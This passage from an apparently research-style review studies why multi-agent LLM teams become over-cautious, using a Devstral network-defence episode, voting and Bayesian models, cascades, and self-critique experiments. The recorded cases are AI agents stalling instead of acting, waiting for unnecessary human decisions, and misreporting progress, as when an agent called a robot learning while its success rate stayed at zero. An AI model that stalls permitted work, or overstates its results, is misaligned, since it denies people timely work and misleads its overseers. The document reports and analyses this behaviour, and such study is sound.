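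A third possibility is that the Planner deliberated instead of gathering evidence. Without self-critique, it called the Analyst 14 times. With self-critique, it called the Analyst 5 times and the critique tools 11 times. The clearest case is step 18, where it examined its own reasoning three times without requesting an assessment of any host.

Two points weaken this explanation. The teams used the network's Analyse action almost equally often, ten times and nine, so the second team kept inspecting machines but asked the Analyst less often to interpret what had changed. Causation could also run the other way, because a Planner that treats the network as calm has little reason to ask for an assessment.

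On balance, the episode is much more direct evidence of passivity than of misread qualifications, and fewer consultations probably contributed. The Planner was also attending to the wrong machine, a more ordinary failure that may have mattered just as much. The published excerpt omits the Planner's step 18 network summary, so it's unclear whether it showed the server as changed. If it did, the Planner overlooked it. Otherwise, the team had no visible sign of its most damaging problem, and a better way of handling doubt between agents would not have helped.

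### How far one chosen pair can be trusted

Bogdanov and colleagues chose this pair of episodes to illustrate the failure, and it is an extreme example. The loss in the episode with critique was 15.9 times the loss in the one without, whereas Devstral's average loss was 3.37 times as high with critique. The gap is wider in this pair because the first team did better than Devstral's average without critique and the second did much worse than its average with critique. Nearly half of Devstral's episodes with critique were catastrophic, so that outcome was not unusual, but we can't tell from one transcript whether the team was also passive in the other catastrophic episodes.

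The pair shows that the failure can happen as the account describes, with long delays and confident advice to wait, but not how often it happens or whether the other models lost points in the same way. Counts of restores, consultations and severity grades across all the matched episodes would answer most of these questions, and the original logs should contain them.

Finding a mistake in a failed run also doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates between agents and compared them with 500 successful ones. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates too. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The largest gap was in what they call persistent wrong framing, found in 60% of failed debates and 8%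 of successful ones. This framing error resembles the Planner's long attachment to User4 more than it resembles a misread doubt, although debates over questions with fixed answers are very different from network defence.

Replaying steps would test cause better than reading more logs. Since the Planner has no memory outside its prompt, someone with the logs could rerun step 18 from the saved prompt with the ActionChooser's tools off, then with the tools on and the severity changed to "high", and see which change moves Restore up the list. Repeating this for several dozen steps would take little compute and would separate the effect of critique from the effect of the Planner's framing.

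### Over-caution in other recorded systems

The closest parallel is an automated research system described in *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It takes a short topic description and develops it through ideas, proposals and experiments into a draft paper. At each stage, one agent produces work and a separate agent criticises it. Sun and colleagues ran the system in more than ten scientific fields and catalogued its failures.

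Sun and colleagues call one of these obedient refinement. A reviewer that had read only the abstract of an existing paper objected, wrongly, that the paper had already covered a proposed idea. The agent refining the idea changed it to avoid the supposed conflict without checking that the conflict existed. After several rounds of this, the proposal had become a safe, uninteresting benchmark. The reviewers also undervalued risky ideas with large potential benefits. Sun and colleagues describe the two habits as a "degradation loop" that pulled research towards mediocrity.

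This is better evidence of a consuming agent failing to weigh doubts than anything in the Devstral episode, because the refiner took an unfounded objection at face value. It isn't a deliberation cascade as defined here, since the objection came from a different agent, not from self-critique, and nobody ran the system with and without the reviewer to measure the loss. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often the refiner accepted such objections.

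Agon's agents also sometimes became passive over time. They might abandon an idea after one negative result, even though a bug was the more likely explanation. After repeated failures, the system sometimes stopped to wait for an unnecessary human decision, and once lost a whole night of computing time this way. The caution built up from a history of failed attempts, and there is no sign that self-critique contributed to it.

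The same system was also prone to overconfidence. It treated a quick trial of five episodes as a finished result. In another case it reported that a robot was learning because a training measure had improved from 0.37 to 0.09, even though the robot's success rate on the task stayed at zero. The agents weighed evidence poorly, and could be over-cautious or overconfident depending on their role and what they had just read.

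Agon's records include a robotics project whose history the system wrote itself. An auditing agent filed 105 reports on the project and raised problems that required a response in every one. Many of the problems were real, but the mildest report cleared an experiment whose result files were all empty. Because the agent always objected, the fact that it objected was no evidence that the work was flawed (a likelihood ratio of one), so the reader has to judge each objection on its content.

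Catalogues of failures in multi-agent systems barely cover over-caution. The best known, MAST, which a Berkeley-led group published in 2025, lists fourteen kinds of failure under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Over-caution is not among them. The closest are repeating steps and failing to ask for clarification, and the Devstral team's run of monitoring and decoys would probably count as repetition.

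Pitre and colleagues have no such category among their six main types either, but they do record failures to recover after an agent declined to answer. These failures became more common when teams grew from three agents to seven, as did cases in which the group suppressed a correct minority answer. In most of the failures they found, agents instead agreed too early or ignored a correction.

Over-caution is also absent from the five likely failures predicted in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper compares five ways of organising the same model to forecast real events, with one failure predicted for each before the experiment began. For example, independent agents whose errors are correlated may reach a confidently wrong consensus, and agents that critique one another may settle too early on a plausible wrong answer.

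These catalogues don't list over-caution, but that is only weak evidence that it is rare. Most of the runs behind them involve programming, mathematics or questions with a fixed answer, where a team loses nothing by taking another turn to think, so an annotator has no reason to record a delay as an error. In CAGE-2, a team that takes an extra turn to think loses points.

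## Formal models of how caution adds up

Devstral's team may have delayed because each agent independently chose to be cautious, or because the Planner gave too much weight to its sub-agents' doubts. Simple mathematical models of these two possibilities show how individually reasonable agents can form an over-cautious team, and which measurements would reveal it.

### When every stage must agree

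*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. In its model of a hierarchy, a project passes through a series of evaluators, any of whom can stop it. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as one evaluator approves it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which accept a project when at least k of their n members approve. A team with an orchestrator is a hierarchy in this sense only if every agent must approve an action, so "chain" is a clearer word for Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy.

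Let p be the probability that an agent endorses a needed action, and q the probability that it endorses an unneeded one. If the agents judge independently, all n of them endorse a needed action with probability pⁿ. The probability that at least k of them do is

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j agents out of n. The same formula with q gives the rate for unneeded actions. The table shows the results for p = 0.7 and q = 0.2.

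| Who has to endorse | Needed actions taken | Unneeded actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 70% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 48.8% |
| At least two of three | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.8% |

The chain of three agents blocks nearly two-thirds of needed actions, although each agent alone would approve 70% of them. It also takes almost no unneeded actions. Whether the chain is over-cautious depends on how much harm comes from blocking a needed action and how much from taking an unneeded one.

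### The cost of each mistake

Let π be the share of cases in which action is necessary, L the loss from failing to act in those cases, and C the cost of acting in the others. A rule that takes needed actions with probability h₁ and unneeded ones with probability h₂ has an expected loss of

πL(1 − h₁) + (1 − π)C h₂.

Dividing by πL doesn't change which rule is best, and leaves (1 − h₁) + κh₂, where κ = (1 − π)C / (πL). κ is high when needless action does a lot of harm or when action is rarely necessary. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses the same ratio to choose voting rules for language models.

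Requiring three endorsements instead of two blocks another 44.1 percentage points of needed actions and 9.6 points of unneeded ones. That is worth doing only if 0.441 < 0.096κ, or κ > 4.59. By the same calculation, one endorsement is best when κ is between 0.05 and 0.49, two when it is between 0.49 and 4.59, and three when it is between 4.59 and 43. If κ is below 0.05, it's better to act every time than to consult the agents, and if κ is above 43, it's better never to act.

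A chain of three careful agents does better than one of them alone only if p − p³ < κ(q − q³), which here means κ > 1.86. Below that value, the chain is over-cautious and does worse than a single agent. Late in the recorded Devstral run, a step of delay lost about as much as 12 restores. With C = L/12, κ exceeds 1.86 only if fewer than about 4% of cases call for a restore.

The costs also set a threshold for a single decision. If the probability that action is necessary is r, waiting loses rL on average and acting loses (1 − r)C, so the better choice is to act when

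r > C / (C + L).

If restoring a healthy machine costs as much as leaving a compromised one running, a defender should restore once the probability of intrusion exceeds 50%. If it costs a twelfth as much (C = L/12), the threshold falls to 1/13, or about 8%, so the defender should restore any machine above that level, even one that is probably healthy. An agent that waits until an intrusion is more likely than not is using the equal-cost threshold, which is too high in this case.

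### Why agents in a chain should be less strict

Suppose κ = 1, and each agent sees a score with normally distributed errors and endorses an action when the score passes a cut-off. For an agent working alone, the cut-off that gives p = 0.7 and q = 0.2 is close to ideal. Its loss is 0.50 on the scale above, compared with 0.495 for the best possible cut-off. Three such agents in a chain have a loss of 0.665. The loss is higher even though no agent has become more cautious, because each still uses a cut-off suited to an agent deciding alone.

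If all three agents lower their cut-offs so that each endorses 93% of needed actions and 54% of unneeded ones, the chain takes 80% of the needed actions and 16% of the unneeded ones. Its loss falls to 0.36. Each agent looks lax on its own, so an auditor who examined only one would probably ask for a stricter cut-off.

In an earlier working paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) derived a general version of this result. Under fairly mild assumptions, evaluators in a chain should set a lower bar than evaluators who can each accept a project alone, because someone else will check what the first evaluator passes, and the second knows that anything it receives has already passed once. Telling every agent to critique its work as if nobody else will check it raises the bar instead.

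The default outcome also matters. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if a project goes ahead unless every evaluator vetoes it, the chain turns into a polyarchy. Doubt leads to inaction in a network-defence team partly because the team does nothing to a host unless someone orders it.

Chains are also slow. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each further evaluation in a sequence delays an accepted project, the loss from delay is greatest in a chain and smallest in a committee whose members judge at the same time. A chain saves effort, though, because later stages don't review what earlier ones reject. With the figures above, a needed action gets 2.19 reviews on average and an unneeded one 1.24, so needed actions wait longer.

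### Doubts as signals

In the chain, a doubt blocks an action, but sub-agents more often just report their doubts and the orchestrator decides how to weigh them. Suppose a proposed answer has a real problem in 10% of cases, and each of three agents flags 70% of real problems and 20% of sound answers. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

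By Bayes' rule, the odds of a problem after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9 and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so one flag raises the odds to 3.5 to 9, a probability of 28%. If the three agents' signals are independent given whether the answer has a problem, the orchestrator can multiply their likelihood ratios.

| What the orchestrator knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real problem |
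|---|---|---|
| One agent flagged the answer; nothing about the others | 3.5 | 28% |
| At least one of three flagged it | 1.99 | 18% |
| Exactly one of three flagged it | 0.49 | 5% |
| Exactly two flagged it | 4.59 | 34% |
| All three flagged it | 42.9 | 83% |

If the orchestrator knows that one agent raised a flag and that two others looked and stayed silent, the probability of a problem falls from 10% to 5%. If it knows only about the flag, the probability nearly triples from that same 10%.

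If an intermediate agent merges the three reports into "reviewers raised concerns", the orchestrator knows only that at least one agent flagged the answer. It can't recover which agents did, so it should assign every flagged answer an 18% probability of a problem. An orchestrator that holds back answers above 15% will stop all of them, though about two-thirds have a single flag and a 5% chance of a problem. One that holds back answers above 25% will let all of them through, including those that all three agents flagged. Losing this information in the hand-off can therefore make a team reckless as easily as over-cautious.

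Over-caution follows more directly when self-critique makes each flag weaker evidence of a problem. Suppose that after critique, agents flag 80% of real problems and 60% of sound answers. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls to 1.33, so three flags imply only a 21% probability of a real problem. An orchestrator that still uses a ratio of 3.5 will estimate 83%. Three flags will also occur on 21.6% of sound answers, up from 0.8%.

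In general, if the orchestrator gives each flag a weight w and the true likelihood ratio is ℓ, then after n flags it overstates the odds of a problem by a factor of (w/ℓ)ⁿ. In this example the factor is 2.6 for one flag and 18 for three. This is probably the clearest formal version of the claim that caution builds up. The effect can occur without any agent being very wrong, as long as the orchestrator hasn't adjusted to how freely its sub-agents now express doubt.

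In a position paper on orchestration, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose that orchestrators do this kind of arithmetic explicitly. A separate program would keep a probability for each question that matters, treat agents' messages as evidence, and consult another agent only when the expected improvement outweighs the cost. They warn that repeated calls can yield correlated evidence, which would make the multiplication above invalid.

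### When agents share their errors

Suppose the three agents run on the same model and tend to notice the same things, so that in half the cases they make one shared judgement. In the other half, they judge independently. With the original flag rates, the likelihood ratio of three flags falls from 42.9 to 5.0. The probability of a real problem is then 36%, but an orchestrator that assumes independence will still estimate it at 83%.

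The same change makes a chain *less* cautious. With the original endorsement rates, the chain takes 52% of needed actions instead of 34%, and 10% of unneeded ones instead of 0.8%. If the agents always agreed, three stages would behave like one. Running every agent on the same model should therefore weaken over-caution that comes from repeated vetoes and strengthen over-caution that comes from counting doubts. An experiment that varied the mix of models could help distinguish the two causes.

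Li and Hai measured how strongly language models' errors correlate, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to approve facts, solutions, programs and answers. They treated each yes-or-no vote as the result of an underlying score and estimated the correlation between those scores. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. A majority vote of three such samples barely reduced the loss. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

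Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates correlation into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven families had ρ = 0.39 on a language-inference task, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of further judges would bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence would have implied 99.99%.

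These figures come from models that all saw the same question. Agents in a hierarchy often see different material, which should make their errors less alike. But they may also rely on each other's descriptions, as the ActionChooser relied on the Planner's severity label, and this can make their errors more alike.

### What self-critique can add

Let Y be the truth about a case, such as whether an intruder is on a server. Let X be everything the agent has to go on, including what it learned in training, and M a message it writes on the basis of X. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result, the data processing inequality, to messages between agents:

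I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X).

A message, including a critique that an agent writes to itself, can't contain more information about the truth (Y) than the material it came from (X). Since the critique (M) depends on Y only through X, adding it to the context leaves the total information about Y unchanged, so I(Y; X, M) = I(Y; X). An ideal reader who had X would learn nothing more about Y from the critique, and writing it would only cause delay.

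*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents assumes an agent extracts everything useful from its context, however long. Language models don't always do this. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison also assumes a fixed budget of reasoning text, and that teams can escape the limit when tasks need separate contexts or outside tools.

So a critique can help by drawing attention to a log entry that the agent had overlooked. In the flag example, it might raise the detection of real problems from 70% to 80% and cut false flags from 20% to 10%, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 3.5 to 8. It might instead produce the 80% and 60% assumed earlier. The inequality allows both outcomes because it only limits how much critique can achieve, and the agent has to make a new observation to raise that limit.

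Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes a related argument about debates between agents. If each round depends only on the round before, information about the original evidence cannot increase on average. It can recover if the agents go back to the evidence.

### Information cascades

Economists have used the word "cascade" for group decisions since the early 1990s. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal about its quality and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

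The first person follows her signal. If the second makes the same choice, the third should copy them even if his own signal disagrees, because their two choices outweigh it. Others then can't infer his signal from his choice, so the fourth person faces the same decision and also copies. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own signals and the group stops learning. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice in about 25% of cases, only slightly better than the 30% for one person alone. If people could see each other's signals, a large group would almost certainly get it right.

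Such cascades can lead to action or inaction, but in one of the paper's examples they can only produce refusals. An author submits a manuscript to one journal after another, and each referee knows about earlier rejections. An acceptance ends the process, so only rejections accumulate. If each referee's signal is right 70% of the time, a good manuscript gets two rejections and becomes unpublishable in 19.5% of cases. Five referees who didn't know about each other's decisions would all reject it only 0.24% of the time, though they would also let through many more bad manuscripts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, cites evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

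A defender that decides at every step whether to restore a server is in a similar position. If it waits, it faces the same question at the next step, with one more wait on record. In the controlled experiment, the Planner's action log recorded earlier decisions to wait and the reasons for them. But each new Planner is the same model with much the same information, so an earlier decision is hardly independent evidence, and a rational reader of the log would give it little weight.

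Language models seem to weigh earlier choices heavily. In the song experiments from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently. This held for 12 of 13 models when agents saw recommendation counts, and for all 13 when the songs were also ranked by those counts. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles discuss loan applications in sequence. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first. When the agents voted independently, order had no effect.

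In the classical model, the failure arises because agents see others' choices without the reasons behind them, so fuller reports should help. Bogdanov and colleagues' explanation differs mainly in that agents misread what they receive. If an orchestrator mistakes routine caveats for warnings, fuller reports may give it more to misread.

### How well the models fit agent teams

The team in the controlled experiment was only partly a chain. A restore had to pass both the ActionChooser and the Planner, but the Analyst had no veto. The ActionChooser also influenced decisions by ranking the options, which a yes-or-no model leaves out.

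The chain model also treats each case as a single decision, whereas the team decided again at every step. A chain that acts on 34.3% of opportunities would restore a compromised machine after about three steps on average. It would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of waiting through all 18 steps from step 7 to step 24, as Devstral's team did. For a wait that long to have an even chance, the team would have to act on only 4% of opportunities. Either critique made the agents far more reluctant than in the example, or something carried the reluctance from one step to the next. The obvious candidates are the action log and the Planner's fixed view of the situation.

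Agents can also correct one another, which a pure chain doesn't allow. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that earlier methods for tracking errors through a team assume that a risky message can only increase the risk for its reader. Their method learns separate effects for correct and incorrect senders, so a reader that catches a mistake can lower the estimated risk. It improved the separation of wrong final answers from right ones by about 0.05 on average, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A capable orchestrator may similarly discard unfounded doubts and act on the rest.

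The table lists the quantities that would show whether a team fits these models.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What would point to a deliberation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rates p and q | How often each agent endorses needed and unneeded actions, with and without critique | Critique lowers p by more than κ times the fall in q |
| Likelihood ratio of a qualification | How often it appears on mistaken reports, divided by how often it appears on correct ones | A ratio close to one |
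| Weight the orchestrator gives it | The odds the orchestrator assigns to a mistake after reading it, divided by the odds before | A weight well above the true ratio |
| Overlap between agents' doubts | The correlation between their flags, measured separately for correct and mistaken reports | A high correlation that the orchestrator ignores |
| Cost ratio κ | How often action is necessary, and the cost of each mistake | A team that waits although κ favours acting |

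The third row matters most for the claim that an orchestrator "cannot distinguish" doubts from warnings. A researcher could give the orchestrator the same report with and without a qualification and ask each time how likely the report is to be mistaken. If the answer rises from 10% to 28%, the orchestrator has given the qualification a weight of 3.5, the factor by which the odds of a mistake increased. Whether that is too much depends on how often the same words appear on correct reports, so the test needs reports that the researcher already knows to be correct or mistaken.

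## Experiments on what critique does to an agent's answer

In the proposed explanation, an orchestrator misreads a sub-agent's doubts. This explanation holds only if critique adds qualifications to a single agent's answers, and adds them about as often to correct answers as to mistaken ones. Researchers have studied these two effects separately, mostly without considering teams of agents.

### Hedging after a manager orders a revision

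The most direct evidence that revision makes an agent hedge comes from *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, in which Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand had teams of agents write business reports about gaming laptops. Each team had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, and worked from a laptop's specifications and customer reviews. Two kinds of team wrote 86 reports in total, one each for the same 43 laptops. For each laptop, Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned five recent models to the roles and used the same assignment in both teams.

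The teams differed only in the Manager's power. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the flat team, the Manager could only comment, and the report was finished once the Critic had reviewed it, so the Writer never revised anything. The experiment therefore compares unrevised drafts with drafts that may have been revised after criticism. It can't show what a Writer would do with criticism it was free to ignore.

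Reports from the hierarchical team contained 5.03 hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "suggests", per 1,000 words, 53% more than the 3.30 in the flat team's reports. Both teams' reports were about 1,000 words long, so the hierarchical team used roughly two extra hedging words per report. These could matter a lot if they qualify the main recommendation rather than a side remark.

The extra hedging appeared only after revision. The hierarchical Writers' first drafts had 3.57 hedging words per 1,000, statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's figure. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised its report, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. Second drafts were also 38 words longer on average. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text, so the Writers mostly preserved their analysis but softened it.

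The Manager chose which drafts to send back, but those drafts contained no more hedging than the rest, so its choices probably don't explain the increase. Asking for a rewrite without giving any criticism might have had some of the same effect, and the experiment had no control for this.

A panel of the same five models scored every report from 1 to 5. The flat team scored higher than the hierarchical team on usefulness (4.72 against 4.62) and, by a similar margin, on clarity. The clarity gap came mainly from conciseness. Strategic depth accounted for about half of the usefulness gap and was the only component of usefulness with a statistically significant difference. Each revision the Manager ordered was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but excluding three runs in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the rules allowed halves that drop. In the 11 runs where the Manager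 ordered no revisions, the hierarchical team scored slightly higher than the flat team, but this is too few runs to support a conclusion.

The judges agreed poorly on scores. Their agreement was 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for usefulness, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on which team scored higher. All five favored the flat team on usefulness, and four did on clarity. The usefulness result holds whichever judge is removed, but the clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three particular judges is removed.

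Two people also compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which, but the result was inconclusive. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, with one rater choosing it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19.

Agachan and colleagues warn that counting hedging words can't distinguish calibrated doubt from evasion. That problem is serious here because the Critic had a tool that compared claims with the source material and labelled some of them unverified, and a Writer was right to soften those claims. The researchers checked only the laptops' specifications, which 85 of the 86 reports restated correctly, and did not measure whether the analysis was true. The experiment therefore shows that revision added hedges, but not whether they were informative.

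The criticism also came from another agent, whose instructions gave it "absolute authority" to order revisions. Agachan and colleagues attribute the softening to sycophancy, a tendency of models trained on human approval to go along with whoever corrects them. A Writer that critiques its own draft has no other agent to go along with, so it might respond differently.

### Whether self-critique lowers confidence

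Self-critique evidently doesn't make every model more cautious. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer questions and state their confidence, then to reassess both in five rounds of self-critique. Llama became less confident over the rounds, while Qwen became more confident. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly held steady.

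The controlled experiment included the same two model families, and distributed self-critique probably harmed Llama and had no measurable effect on Qwen. The match suggests a pattern, but two families are too few to establish one, and answering quiz questions has little in common with defending a network.

Zong and colleagues also measured whether confidence became a better guide to correctness after self-critique. Across the models, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics. On one set of factual questions, a small Qwen model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well before and after self-critique (0.628 and 0.630, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.195 to 0.238. Critique shifted this model's confidence without making it more informative, as the proposed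 explanation requires. However, the model became more confident without good reason, which is the opposite of over-caution.

A model's reaction to a critique may depend on who it thinks wrote the critique. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice attributed to a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. They had invented the second model, so they could make its advice agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or be neutral, and could set the stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. They asked 2,000 questions in 36 versions each.

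Showing Gemma its own answer, rather than hiding it, reduced how often it changed that answer from 32.5% of cases to 13.1%. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma's confidence was 0.21 higher than Bayes' rule would justify, even though the blank advice gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model.

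Disagreement had the opposite effect. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its opinion has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change Gemma's confidence. Yet when this adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. In tests, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement.

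The two biases can offset each other. When Gemma saw both its own answer and opposing advice, it ended up slightly overconfident. An agent that recognises a critique as its own may therefore become more confident in its answer, whereas one that takes it for outside opposition may lose too much confidence. The critique tool used by Bogdanov and colleagues returns the agent's reasoning where outside information normally arrives, which might encourage the second reaction. A simple experiment could test this guess by labelling the same critique as either the agent's own or another agent's.

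Lower confidence contributes to over-caution only if it changes what an agent does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when four models declined to answer a question. A model's stated confidence helped predict whether it declined, even after controlling for the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. Stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than those probabilities did. If a critique lowers stated confidence without good reason, the agent may well decline more often, but this correlation can't prove that it would.

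### Whether a second look finds real mistakes

Research on self-correction offers a different test of whether doubts are informative, because it checks answers against the truth both before and after a second look. In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Models are much better now, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

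Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, separate two steps in a second look. The agent first has to decide that an answer needs changing (detection), and then has to produce a better one (correction). They count a detection whenever the agent changes its answer. Their miscorrection rate is the share of changed answers that end up wrong:

miscorrection rate = P(new answer is wrong | the agent changed its answer).

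They describe nine test conditions, but their list of experiments contains eight pairings of a model with a set of questions:

- GPT-4.1 on hard mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics
- Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hard mathematics and the science questions
- GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss-120b on the hard mathematics
- a very small Llama model on school mathematics

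In all eight, three agents debated over five rounds. In seven, a single agent also reviewed and revised its own answer. The researchers analysed 14 of these 15 runs and dropped one with only nine changed answers. The miscorrection rate ranged from 53% to 94% across the 14 runs, and from 65% to 89% in those where an agent revised its own answer.

These rates overstate the harm because they include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. Revision lowers accuracy only if it spoils more answers than it corrects. In the competition-mathematics debates, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points.

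Nilayam and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that many more changes began with a correct answer than the under 2% they state. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and 65.87% of the changed answers ended up wrong. The other changes corrected 7.4% of all answers, but accuracy still fell by about 2 points, so the review must have turned roughly 9.4% of all answers from right to wrong. Of every 100 changes, about 34 corrected a wrong answer, 43 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 22 replaced one wrong answer with another. Unreadable answers could shift these numbers somewhat, but they were too rare to bring 43% down to 2%.

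The same figures show that GPT-4.1's doubts were informative. It changed about 14% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, so a change raised the probability that the first answer was wrong from 34% to 57%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at identifying which answers to doubt but poor at replacing them. If it had kept its first answer and attached a doubt, an orchestrator would have had good reason to take the doubt seriously. This result covers only one model and one set of questions, but it is evidence against the idea that doubts from self-critique are generally uninformative.

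How well reviewing an answer works depends heavily on whether the agent can check it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on several kinds of task without outside feedback. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on four sets of questions. In the logic puzzles, the model has to find a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a formula, which is hard to find but easy to check.

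| Task | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

The model corrected most of its mistakes on the logic puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, it changed three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy there still rose slightly because it had few right answers to lose, but this looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. All five models improved on the logic puzzles. Among the hard reasoning tasks, the average gain tended to be larger on tasks that were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

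In the same study, models played the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns after reviewing it, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved after reviewing theirs. When an agent revises almost every answer, a revision doesn't indicate whether the original answer was bad. The auditor in the Agon research system, which objected to every report, had a similar problem.

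Reasoning models, by contrast, tend to keep their first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined how eight of them reflected after reaching a first candidate answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This reflection wastes time but shows little sign of escalating doubt.

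Models can nevertheless catch errors in their own reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in models' chains of reasoning and found that the models, even those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected them before finishing the answer. A model may spot a planted mistake more easily than one that comes from its own misunderstanding, since it would probably not have made the planted one itself.

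Most of these tests require a single final answer, so an agent can act on a doubt only by changing its answer. They measure how well models find mistakes, but not how often a model would keep its answer and hedge, as a sub-agent can when it writes a report.

### Deliberation in place of action

An agent can also become passive without expressing doubt, by thinking when it should act. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in agents that fix bugs in real software, in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. For example, a programmer overthinks by speculating about why a test fails instead of running it.

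Researchers collected 4,018 records of 19 models trying to fix faults. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each record for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had succeeded. Four experts also scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as the others, and models with higher scores fixed fewer faults.

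The researchers found three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent makes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them. In premature disengagement, it gives up or declares the job finished based on what it expects to happen, without checking. In what they call rogue actions, it issues several commands that depend on each other at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. Only analysis paralysis clearly resembles over-caution, and rogue actions are closer to recklessness. A high overthinking score therefore doesn't mean an agent was cautious.

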